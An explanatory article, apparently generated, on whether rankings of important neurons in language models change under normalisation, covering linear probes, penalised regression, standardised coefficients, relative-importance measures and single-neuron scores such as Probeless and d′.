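# Do rankings of important neurons in language models survive normalisation?

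## What is a neuron ranking, and what does it mean to normalise it?

A neuron ranking is a list of a language model's neurons ordered by some score. The score may estimate how much each neuron matters to the model's output, or how closely its activity follows a concept such as plural number, past tense or the French language. Researchers use rankings to find where a model holds a piece of knowledge, to remove parts it doesn't need, or to change its behaviour by altering a few neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, define a ranking as a permutation of the neurons, from which a researcher takes the first k. A single layer of BERT, a model common in the early studies, has 768 neurons and so 768! possible orders. That is far too many to search, so most methods give each neuron an importance score and sort by it.

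Many of these scores depend on the scale of each neuron's activation, which is the number the neuron takes on a given token (a word or piece of a word). One neuron's activation may stay within a few tenths of zero while another's runs into the thousands, and training does not put the two on a common scale. Rescaling the activations to a common scale before scoring might change the order of the ranking, and it is not obvious which order to believe.

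### Hidden-state dimensions and MLP neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Antverg and Belinkov rank the coordinates of this vector, while other researchers rank units inside the layers. Both are called neurons, but they behave differently enough that every result needs to be labelled with the kind it concerns.

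Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the design of the Llama models, which Qwen and Mistral largely share. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each block takes a normalised copy of the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

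H_next = H + F(Norm(H))

Each block only adds to the running vector, so the vector persists from the first block to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a hidden-state dimension.

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block. In the original transformer, the block multiplied its input by one weight matrix, set negative results to zero and multiplied by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried gated versions, in which two weighted sums of the input replace the one. The version called SwiGLU is now usual in open models. For each neuron it computes a gate value g and an up-projection value u, and combines them:

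h = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is large and positive, so the gate controls how much of u gets through. The product h is the neuron's activation. The block then multiplies h by the neuron's output weights, a vector w with the same dimension as the residual stream, and adds h·w to the stream. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a neuron's contribution as h·w.

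Both the size of the output weights and the sign of the activation matter when ranking such neurons. The length of a neuron's contribution is |h| times the length of w, so a small activation with large output weights can add more to the stream than a large activation with small ones. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u, so the neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Averaging |h| rather than h over many tokens prevents these activations from cancelling and giving a very active neuron an average near zero.

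Papers define "neuron" differently. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for one output row of any weight matrix in a layer, including attention matrices, so its rankings cover more than MLP neurons.

### Encoding a concept and using it

A high rank can support two different claims. A neuron *encodes* a concept if its activation carries information about that concept, for example if the activation alone is enough to tell singular nouns from plural better than chance. The model *uses* the neuron for a concept if changing the activation changes the output with respect to that concept, as when a predicted "makes" becomes "made" for a tense neuron. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes both kinds of claim, auditing 17 models for neurons tuned to particular numbers (encoding) and for neurons whose removal hurts one language more than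 another (use).

Antverg and Belinkov showed that the neurons that encode an attribute can differ from the neurons the model uses. They ranked hidden-state dimensions from a multilingual version of BERT in three ways. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the activations. The second used a probe that models activations as Gaussian and adds neurons greedily, one at a time. The third, which they named Probeless, needed no classifier. It ranked each neuron by the absolute difference between its mean activation on words with one value of the attribute and its mean on words with another. They tested encoding by training fresh probes on only the top k neurons. They tested use by shifting the top k neurons towards the mean of the other class and counting how often the model then predicted the same word with the attribute changed.

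The Gaussian ranking was the best of the three for encoding when k was small, but generally the worst for use. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting 80 neurons from the Probeless list produced the intended change in 40% of predictions, while the Gaussian list levelled off at 16% with 140 neurons. The kind of intervention mattered at least as much as the ranking, so a claim about use has to specify the intervention. Shifting 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors in 49% of cases, 37% being of the intended sort, whereas setting the same 50 to zero caused errors in 1% of cases, none of the intended sort.

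The usual scores for MLP neurons mostly measure how much the model uses a neuron. *NEAT* (2025) uses baselines that include how much removing the neuron lowers the log-probability of the model's top prediction, the length of the neuron's output weights, the size of its activation, and the product of these last two. Only the removal score measures an effect on the whole model's output. The others use size as a proxy for importance, and normalisation changes those sizes.

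### Three meanings of "normalisation"

"Normalisation" can mean an operation on recorded data, on a model's weights, or inside the model's computation. If a table of recorded activations has one row per token and one column per neuron, the formulas differ mainly in whether they normalise each column (one neuron across tokens) or each row (one token across neurons).

| Operation | Formula | Statistics taken over | Changes the model? |
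|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score (standardisation) | (a − μ) / σ | one neuron, many tokens | no |
| Min-max | (a − min) / (max − min) | one neuron, many tokens | no |
| Unit length | a / ‖a‖ | one token, all neurons in the vector | no |
| Function-preserving rescaling | some weights × c, others ÷ c | none | weights yes, outputs no |
| LayerNorm | gain · (a − μ) / σ | one token, all neurons in the vector | part of it |
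| RMSNorm | gain · a / √(mean of a²) | one token, all neurons in the vector | part of it |

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, applied z-scores, min-max scaling and unit length to recorded activations of BERT and similar models. The choice of method can change a ranking. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on plural nouns and 8 on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 20, while neuron B averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A ranks higher by raw difference in means, 2 to 0.4, but B ranks higher after z-scoring, 1.6 to 0.1. Scaling to unit length does not remove the difference in spread, because it divides every neuron in a token's vector by the same number, so A still varies much more than B. *GLASS* (2025), which scores MLP neurons by average activation size, uses this kind of scaling to make tokens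 and layers comparable while keeping the differences in size between neurons on a given token, which the score is meant to rank.

A z-score also depends on which tokens are used to compute μ and σ. Sajjad and colleagues computed them over all the word occurrences in their dataset. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) computes them over the tokens of a single response, to remove each response's baseline. This also removes any steady difference between responses, so if a neuron's activation was high throughout one response and low throughout the next, its z-scores would not show the difference.

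Rescaling the weights changes the model but not the data. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of a gated neuron's up-projection weights and output weights changes the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour the same. Similarly, multiplying the up-projection weights by ten and dividing the output weights by ten makes the neuron look ten times as active without changing any of the model's outputs.

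Language models apply LayerNorm or RMSNorm to every token, but neither layer standardises each neuron across inputs, even though their formulas resemble the z-score. Both compute their statistics across the neurons of one layer for a single input (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019, *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*). By contrast, *Layer Normalization* (2016) describes an earlier method, batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its variance over the training data. RMSNorm without its gain is unit-length scaling times a constant, so it preserves the ratio between any two coordinates. Zhang and Sennrich also show that multiplying the whole preceding weight matrix by a constant leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, but multiplying only one neuron's weights changes it.

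The normalisation layer also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sun and colleagues leave the gain out of their formulas because the next weight matrix can absorb it. Moving the gain into that matrix doesn't affect the function the model computes, but it changes the scale of a hidden-state dimension recorded just after the normalisation layer.

### Why some neurons run so much larger than others

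Activations grow with depth partly because each layer adds its output to a running sum. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has an expected squared length of L, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that a further layer then needs an output of length about √L to have much effect on it. The length grows faster when successive updates point the same way, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes an approximately linear rise early in training. Real models are less regular than either account. Sajjad and colleagues found very high variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, and extremely low variance in the last two layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

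Scale also varies greatly within a layer. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 recent open models. The largest absolute value ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B, where the median coordinate of the same token's vector was 31. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream. A few such outlier dimensions can dominate any score based on raw size. The study recorded the gate value g but not the product h, so its results apply more to hidden-state dimensions than to MLP neurons.

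Whether that dominance is misleading depends on the claim. Sun and colleagues trace the extreme values to one or two early blocks, which add them to a few coordinates on a few tokens. The values then stay almost constant until late blocks cancel them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that such coordinates can dominate the length of the vector while adding little to its variation across inputs. A coordinate that has the same value for every text cannot distinguish plural from singular, so its size is misleading when the claim is about encoding.

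A large coordinate may matter for a claim about what the model uses. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports from earlier work that massive activations act as a built-in bias on attention, and that removing them can damage a trained model. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the model's design can suppress them without harming language modelling. These findings are compatible because a trained model may depend on a large coordinate that a model with a different design would not need.

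For ordinary neurons, the problem is less dramatic but harder to settle. Multiplying an activation by a constant destroys no information, so what a neuron encodes gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. Its influence on the output, however, depends on both its activation and the weights that later multiply it. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies an MLP neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector, because the activation alone shows how strongly the neuron responds but not how much it changes the hidden state. Sajjad and colleagues recommend z-scoring before training a probe, but concede that a neuron's variance, which z-scoring removes, can itself be a sign of importance.

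### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To say that a ranking survives normalisation, one needs a measure of how far two lists agree. Three are common. Spearman correlation compares complete rankings. If d is the difference between a neuron's places in the two lists, and n is the number of neurons, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Every neuron counts, including the hundreds in the middle that nobody will look at. Top-k overlap considers only the head of the list: the number of neurons common to both top-k sets, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the size of the two sets combined. For lists of equal length, an overlap of s gives a Jaccard index of s / (2 − s), so the Jaccard figure is always the lower unless the lists match completely or not at all.

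The choice of agreement measure can change how stable a ranking looks. Eswar and colleagues ranked weight rows in Llama 3.1 8B using 8 text samples and again using 128. For one attribution method, which traces the output back through the layters to score each row, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.913 but a Jaccard index of 0.635 at a 30% cut, meaning that the cuts shared about 78% of their rows. Ranking by mean activation size was much more stable, at 0.994 and 0.934. Yet when they zeroed the 30% of rows that each method rated least important, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) reached about 140,000 for mean activation and 830 for the attribution method. A method can therefore produce repeatable rankings and still misjudge which rows matter.

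Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. If two top-100 lists are drawn at random from 768 neurons, each neuron in one list has a probability of 100/768 of appearing in the other, so the expected number in common is 100²/768, or about 13. For three random lists, the expected number common to all three is 100³/768², or about 1.7. Antverg and Belinkov use these baselines. Thirteen shared neurons give a top-k overlap of 0.13 and a Jaccard index of about 0.07, and the count for two random lists typically differs from 13 by about three. For lists of fixed length, the baseline depends on the size of the pool. With 4,096 neurons, two random top-100 lists share only 2.4 on average. If each list instead contains the top 30% of neurons, the expected overlap is 30% whatever the pool size.

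In layer 7, the Probeless lists for number in Spanish and number in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, more than chance can explain. Antverg and Belinkov interpret such shared neurons as ones that matter for an attribute across languages. But the Probeless score is a difference in raw activation units, so a hidden-state dimension with a wide range tends to score high for any attribute in any language. Some of the 70 may be on both lists for that reason, and repeating the count on standardised activations would show how many.

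## Why do a probe's weights depend on the units of the neurons?

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations, and researchers often rank neurons by the size of their weights in that sum. But each weight also converts one neuron's units into the units of the prediction. A neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to change the prediction as much as a neuron with large activations. A ranking by weight therefore partly reflects the scale of the activations.

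### How Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced a method of this kind called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. They ran text through recurrent translation and language models, an older design than the transformer, and recorded the hidden state for each word. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict a label for the word, such as its part of speech, from the recorded values. Training minimises

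L(θ) = −Σ log P(label | activations) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the weights. The first term measures prediction error and the other two penalise large weights. A probe with only the λ₁ penalty is a lasso, one with only the λ₂ penalty is a ridge regression, and one with both is an elastic net. The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, but it tends to keep one of a group of correlated neurons and drop the others. Ridge regression spreads the weight over the whole group. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected to find both single specialised neurons and groups that work together.

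For one label, the procedure ranks neurons by |θ|. For a set of labels, it starts with the few neurons that hold a small percentage of each label's total absolute weight, then raises the percentage step by step and adds new neurons as they appear. Dalvi and colleagues also measured how widely a model spreads a concept by counting the neurons that held 25% of the label's total. They found several dozen for nouns and verbs but only a couple for months of the year.

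Ranking by weight also takes little compute. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, point out that even stepwise selection, which trains a model to find each next neuron, is infeasible with so many neurons, whereas one trained probe ranks the neurons separately for every label. Ranking by weight can also be done with a single penalty. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes a lasso probe that ranks by |θ|, and Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, offer lasso, ridge and elastic-net versions in one toolkit.

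Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to hidden-state dimensions in BERT and three other models. They concatenated the dimensions of all layers (for BERT, 13 layers of 768 dimensions, or 9,984 in total) and trained a single probe on the result. A new probe trained on only the top 400 dimensions reached 95.9% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 96.0% for all 9,984. They argue that a single probe treats the layers equally, so the top-ranked dimensions show which layers contribute most to a task. This is true only if weights in different layers are comparable, and the variance of activations differs greatly between layers.

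Neither team describes standardising the activations before training the probe. Their code may have done so anyway, but Sajjad and colleagues later ran the method on both raw and z-scored activations and treated z-scoring as the new step, which suggests that the original rankings came from raw activations. They found that z-scoring changed which layers supplied the top part-of-speech neurons. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, lists differences in variance between layers as a weakness of linear probes and repeats the advice to z-score first. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) follows that advice and says that z-scoring gives a better ranking, though a change in the ranking does not by itself show that it has improved.

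### Weights without a penalty

Suppose a probe trained without a penalty on its weights gives a neuron with activation x the weight w. If we multiply every activation of this neuron by c, a weight of w/c produces the same predictions, because (w/c)(cx) = wx. The prediction error is also the same, so w/c is the best weight for the rescaled neuron. This holds for any number of neurons and for both linear and logistic regression, because both use the activations only through the weighted sum.

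A probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence for a ranking by raw weights. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 could move it from the top of the list to the bottom without changing any prediction. Durrani and colleagues also trained their probes on random labels, to check that good performance came from the model's representation and not from memorised words. This check also compares accuracies, so it cannot detect a problem of scale.

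The usual remedy is the standardised coefficient

β = w · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. It measures how much the weighted sum changes when the neuron rises by one standard deviation. Rescaling a neuron by a positive c leaves it unchanged, because (w/c)(cσ) = wσ, and a negative c only flips its sign. Textbooks often divide by the standard deviation of the predicted variable as well, but that number is the same for every neuron and does not affect the order. An unpenalised probe trained on z-scored activations yields β directly, since subtracting the mean changes only the constant term.

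Consider two uncorrelated neurons that together determine a quantity y exactly:

y = 0.1·A + 1·B

Neuron A has a standard deviation of 10 and a raw weight of 0.1, while neuron B has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a raw weight of 1. B therefore ranks first by raw weight. Multiplying each weight by its neuron's standard deviation gives standardised coefficients of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so A now ranks first, and it accounts for 80% of the variance of y (1.0² out of 1.0² + 0.5²). Units also affect measures of how widely a model spreads a concept across neurons. The top neuron's share of the total weight is 91% with raw weights (B) but 67% with standardised ones (A). A finding that months of the year occupy only a couple of neurons might therefore change if the researchers standardised the activations first.

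Dalvi and colleagues tested their raw-weight ranking in a way that takes activations into account. They kept the top 10% of neurons, set the rest to zero and ran the trained probe again. For English parts of speech in a translation model, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8%. Keeping the bottom 10% instead gave 15.8%, so the ranking is far better than its reverse. They did not compare it with a ranking by standardised coefficients, which might have done better still.

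### How penalties bring scale back in

A penalty on the weights makes the effect of scale harder to predict. Without one, raw weights rank low-variance neurons too high. The penalty works in the opposite direction. It applies at the same rate to every weight, whatever the neuron's units, and neurons with small activations need larger weights to have the same influence on the prediction, so the penalty shrinks their weights the most.

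Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give the exact solution for uncorrelated inputs. If the average error is ½E(y − xw)² and the penalty is λ₁|w| + (λ₂/2)w², then a neuron whose unpenalised weight is w* receives the weight

w = sign(w*) · max(σ²|w*| − λ₁, 0) / (σ² + λ₂)

The lasso is the case λ₂ = 0, and ridge regression is the case λ₁ = 0. With each active penalty set to 0.3, the two example neurons receive these weights:

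| Probe | A, raw | B, raw | First | A, z-scored | B, z-scored | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.100 | 1.000 | B | 1.000 | 0.500 | A |
| Lasso | 0.097 | 0 | A | 0.700 | 0.200 | A |
| Ridge | 0.0997 | 0.455 | B | 0.769 | 0.385 | A |
| Elastic net | 0.0967 | 0 | A | 0.538 | 0.154 | A |

On raw activations, the lasso reduces A's weight only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.1 − 0.3/100 = 0.097. It drops B because 1 − 0.3/0.25 is negative, so the weight becomes zero. On z-scored activations, it subtracts 0.3 from each weight and keeps both neurons. Ridge regression never drops a neuron, but on raw activations it reduces B's weight by 55% and A's by only 0.3%. On z-scored activations, it reduces both weights by 23%, which preserves their order.

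The ranking on raw activations also depends on the strength of the penalty. B ranks first in the raw lasso until λ₁ reaches about 0.226, and A ranks first after that. Durrani and colleagues chose the penalties separately for each task. For BERT, they used λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01 for parts of speech, but 0.00001 and 0.000001 for CCG supertagging, a detailed syntactic labelling task. If the activations were raw, the penalty disadvantaged low-variance neurons much more in the first task than in the second. Some of the difference between the two tasks' rankings might therefore come from the penalties rather than from where BERT stores grammar.

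Standardising changes how the penalty treats each weight but does not make it neutral. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing each input by its standard deviation is equivalent to keeping the raw inputs and penalising each weight by λ₁σ|w| + (λ₂/2)σ²w². They also point out that the final weights can be converted back to the original units, which is useful for prediction but can reverse a ranking. In the example, the z-scored lasso weights of 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.07 and 0.4 in raw units, and B is first again. Even a probe trained on z-scored activations therefore gives a scale-dependent ranking if a researcher converts its weights back before sorting.

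Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. With plain gradient descent, each step moves a weight in proportion to its neuron's variance. With a step size of 0.01, A's weight reaches its final value of 0.1 in one step, while B's weight is only 0.22 after a hundred steps, and its final value is 1. Durrani and colleagues stopped after ten passes over the data. They used Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, so these figures do not apply to their probes. But if training stops before a probe's weights settle, they can depend on the units, even with both penalties at zero.

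Larsson and Wallin showed these effects on real data by fitting the lasso to four datasets, once after standardising the inputs and once after dividing each input by its largest absolute value. They chose the penalty by cross-validation each time. In the triazines dataset, the five inputs with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of exactly zero under the other scaling. In another dataset, two of the top five dropped out. The study compared two reasonable normalisations, rather than raw and normalised inputs, and its datasets did not involve neurons. However, the mechanism is the same as in the example and applies to any penalised linear probe.

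### The debate over standardised coefficients

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether standardised coefficients are a good measure of importance. The main argument for them is that raw coefficients in different units cannot be compared. A weight per year and a weight per dollar have no common scale, and measuring both variables in standard deviations provides one.

The main argument against standardised coefficients, which King made in 1986 and Greenland and colleagues also made, is that a standard deviation depends on the sample. Suppose a second set of texts varies less in whatever A responds to, so that A's standard deviation is 4 instead of 10. The relation y = 0.1·A + 1·B is unchanged, but A's standardised coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and B now ranks first. A researcher comparing rankings from news articles and computer code could mistake such a change in ranking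 for a change in how the neurons relate to the concept.

King's objection is strongest where the original units mean something, as years and dollars do, so that a researcher can report the effect of one more year without using the standard deviation. Neurons have no such units, because a gated MLP neuron can be rescaled almost arbitrarily without changing what the model computes. The objection therefore doesn't justify using raw weights to measure importance, but a standardised ranking still describes the neurons only on a particular set of texts and should be reported with that set.

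Gelman, in a 2008 paper that Larsson and Wallin discuss, argued that ordinary standardised coefficients give too much prominence to continuous inputs compared with binary ones. He proposed dividing continuous inputs by two standard deviations, which makes their coefficients roughly comparable to those of binary inputs. A binary input that is 0 or 1 equally often has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two standard deviations equal the full step from 0 to 1. If all the inputs are continuous activations, Gelman's rule doubles every standardised coefficient and leaves the ranking unchanged. It affects the ranking only when a probe also has binary inputs, such as whether a neuron fired.

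Bring proposed a different change in 1994. A regression weight describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed, but an ordinary standard deviation includes variation that the input shares with the others. Bring's partial standard deviation counts only the part the others cannot predict. Apart from a correction for sample size, it is

σ · √(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the neuron's variance that a regression on the other neurons explains. Suppose A keeps a standardised coefficient of 1.0 but has a correlation of 0.95 with another neuron. Its partial version is about 0.31. If B is uncorrelated with everything else, it stays at 0.5 and moves ahead of A. Both versions are unaffected by rescaling, so invariance cannot settle which of them to use.

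A related problem affects neurons that are silent on most tokens, because standardising shrinks their coefficients. These neurons behave much like the binary inputs that Larsson and Wallin studied. Suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1 and each add 1 to y when they are on. One is on for half the tokens and the other for 1% of them. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so their standardised coefficients differ by a factor of about five, although each has the same effect when it fires. A lasso with λ = 0.3 on standardised inputs keeps the common neuron and drops the rare one.

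Larsson and Wallin show that dividing each binary input by its variance, instead of its standard deviation, removes this effect of rarity from the lasso. Both neurons in the example then receive a weight of 0.7 in the original units. The right divisor for ridge regression is the standard deviation. For the elastic net, which Linguistic Correlation Analysis uses, no such divisor works, so the solution is to give each weight its own penalty. All three corrections make the estimates noisier. In their simulations with 500 observations and 1,000 inputs, an unscaled lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to an input that was 1 in 99% of cases, even though the input had a real effect. Dividing by larger powers of the variance recovered such inputs, but their weights varied more from sample to sample.

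Whether to remove the effect of a neuron's rarity depends on the purpose of the ranking. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens should count for less when ranking neurons by how much they contribute to predictions over a whole body of text, but its rarity is irrelevant when studying what it does when it fires. A search for neurons that respond to months of the year is closer to the second purpose, and ordinary z-scoring can push such neurons down the list when the probe has a lasso penalty.

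### Correlated neurons

Standardising removes the effect of units, but it does not determine how weight is divided between neurons that carry the same information. Suppose A has an exact copy, A′, and both are standardised. If the right total weight is 1, a probe makes the same predictions whether that weight is all on A, all on A′, or divided between them in any other way.

How the weight is split between the two neurons depends on the penalty. If the total weight is 1, the lasso penalty is the same for every division into two positive parts, so the split depends on arbitrary details of the training procedure. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when each neuron receives 0.5. This split is repeatable, but it makes shared information look unimportant. If ten identical neurons carry the strongest signal in a layer, each gets a tenth of the weight, and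 a single neuron with a fifth of the group's influence ranks above all ten.

With raw activations, the split depends on scale instead. If A′ is a copy of A multiplied by ten, the lasso gives all the credit to A′, because a weight of 0.1 on A′ has the same effect as a weight of 1 on A and a smaller penalty. Ridge regression gives A′ 99% of the credit. Standardising removes this bias. In a probe on all layers, it prevents layers with large activations from gaining credit this way when they repeat information from earlier layers.

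Language models have a lot of this overlap. Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe for English parts of speech on only the bottom 10% of neurons, and it reached 80.6%, against 89.1% for a new probe on the top 10%. The original probe had reached only 15.8% with the same bottom neurons. Most of the information in them was also available from higher-ranked neurons, so the original probe gave them little weight. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad conclude from their work on transformers that many different subsets of neurons carry the same information. A low place in a probe's ranking is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does not encode a concept.

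The NeuroX toolkit can cluster neurons and keep a non-redundant set before probing. This makes the remaining weights easier to interpret, but the choice of which neuron to keep from each cluster is still partly arbitrary, so the resulting ranking is best read as a ranking of clusters, each represented by one neuron.

### Sharing credit fairly, and what it costs

Statisticians have developed several measures of relative importance for correlated inputs. Most start from R², the share of the variance of y that a regression explains. Rescaling a neuron does not change the predictions of an unpenalised regression, so it does not change R² or any measure computed only from R² values.

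Dominance analysis compares neurons two at a time. Neuron i completely dominates neuron j if adding i raises R² by more than adding j does, whichever subset of the other neurons is already in the regression. Many pairs will have no winner, because which neuron adds more depends on the subset. Weaker versions compare the average increase over subsets of each size, or over all sizes. The full analysis needs a regression for every subset, which is about a million regressions for 20 neurons and about 10²³¹ for the 768 hidden-state dimensions in one layer of BERT.

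The LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, adds neurons to the regression one at a time and records how much each raises R². It then averages each neuron's increase over all possible orders:

share of neuron i = average over orders of [R² with i and the neurons before it − R² with only the neurons before it]

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It equals the version of dominance analysis that averages over all sizes. The shares add up to the R² of the full regression. In the example, A's share is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. If A has an exact copy, A and its copy each have a share of 0.4, and B's share is still 0.2.

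A neuron can also get a share of the variance when the formula for y does not contain it. This happens if we add a neuron C that has a correlation of 0.9 with A and none with B. On its own, C explains 0.648 of the variance of y, but it explains nothing more once A is in the regression. C's share is the average of these two values, 0.324, and A's share falls to 0.476. C now ranks above B, whose share is still 0.2, although C's regression weight is zero. This ranking is reasonable if the claim is about encoding, since C's activation does carry information about y, but misleading if the claim is about which neurons are needed to predict y.

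Averaging over all 768! orders is impossible, but a random sample of orders gives an estimate. Once the correlations are known, one matrix factorisation produces all the increases for one order. This takes roughly 150 million operations for 768 neurons and 330 billion for BERT's 9,984, so an ordinary workstation can process a thousand random orders for one layer, but the whole model requires much more computation. The sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of orders. The average share among 768 neurons is at most 0.13% of the variance, so identifying the leading neurons may take far fewer orders than ranking those in the middle.

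Relative weights avoid sampling because they need only one decomposition of the correlation matrix, which is practical even for 9,984 neurons. The method replaces the standardised neurons with the closest set of uncorrelated variables, measures how much each variable explains, and divides that amount among the neurons according to how strongly each is related to the variable. In the example with A, B and C, it gives the same shares as LMG (0.476, 0.2 and 0.324), but the two methods generally differ when more than two neurons are correlated. Standardising the neurons first makes the shares invariant to their units. If the method starts from raw neurons, the shares depend on the units because the closest set of uncorrelated variables does.

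Permutation importance needs no new regressions. It shuffles one neuron's activations across tokens, keeps everything else fixed and measures how much the probe's error rises. For an unpenalised linear probe with squared error, the expected rise is 2w²σ², or twice the square of the standardised coefficient. The rise is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the order is the same as before. The results also depend on how the probe divides weight between correlated neurons. If ridge regression splits A's weight equally with an exact copy, shuffling either one raises the error by 0.5, while shuffling both with the same permutation raises it by 2.

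| Measure | Does rescaling a neuron change it? | Two exact copies | Work for 768 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | yes | split depends on the penalty and the units | one regression |
| Standardised coefficient | no | split depends on the penalty | one regression |
| Coefficient with partial standard deviation | no | both fall to zero | one regression and one matrix inverse |
| Full dominance analysis | no | tie | about 10²³¹ regressions |
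| LMG (Shapley) | no | equal shares | one factorisation per sampled order |
| Relative weights | no, if standardised first | equal shares | one matrix decomposition |
| Permutation importance | no, if predictions stay the same | depends on the probe's split | one test per neuron, no new regressions |

The entries marked "no" hold for a regression without a penalty, or with a penalty on standardised activations. In practice, a probe on thousands of neurons usually needs a penalty, because with too few labelled words it can fit the training data perfectly and still predict badly. If the penalty acts on raw activations, R² depends on the units, and so does every measure built from it. In the example, the lasso on raw activations drops B, so B's permutation importance is zero, whereas it is positive when the same lasso is fitted to z-scored activations.

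## Which single-neuron scores change when activations are rescaled?

Many rankings use scores computed directly from each neuron's activations on some text, without a probe. The score might be the neuron's average activation, or the difference between its averages on plural and singular nouns. Each score depends on only one neuron's activations, so a line or two of algebra shows which kinds of rescaling affect it.

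This section considers five operations on activations. Rescaling multiplies one neuron's activations by a positive number c. A shift adds a constant b to each activation, and a sign flip multiplies each by −1. An increasing transformation, such as cubing, changes the values but keeps their order. Per-token normalisation divides all the activations on a token by one number, usually the length of that token's activation vector. Z-scoring is a shift followed by a rescaling, so it cannot change a score that is invariant to both.

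Rescaling can reorder a ranking only if it scales neurons by different amounts, as z-scoring does. Multiplying every neuron's activations by ten makes every difference in means ten times as large, so the order stays the same.

### Scores in raw units

The Probeless score of Antverg and Belinkov also covers attributes with more than two values, such as grammatical case. It adds up the differences over all pairs of values:

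score = Σ |mean on value z − mean on value z′|

For a concept with two values, the score is |μ₁ − μ₀|, where μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation on tokens with the concept and μ₀ is its mean on the others. Multiplying the activations by a positive constant c multiplies the score by c, since |cμ₁ − cμ₀| = c|μ₁ − μ₀|. Flipping the sign of every activation or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score, because the absolute value removes the sign and the constant cancels in the subtraction.

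Multiplying a neuron's activations by c and adding b changes their mean from μ to cμ + b and their variance from σ² to c²σ². The maximum, like the mean, depends on both c and b. After z-scoring, every neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so neurons can no longer be ranked by either.

Consider three neurons, with a standard deviation that is the same on both groups of tokens:

| Neuron | Mean on concept tokens | Mean on other tokens | Standard deviation |
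|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The differences in means are 2 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, so Probeless ranks them A, C, B. But A's two groups of values overlap almost completely, while B's hardly overlap.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standardised difference measures the gap between the means in standard deviations:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

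Rescaling activations by c multiplies both the numerator and denominator of d′ by c, so the score doesn't change. Adding a constant has no effect either, and flipping the sign of the activations changes only the sign of d′. Neurons A, B and C score 0.5, 3 and 1, so the order is now B, C, A, but A ranked above B on the raw scores.

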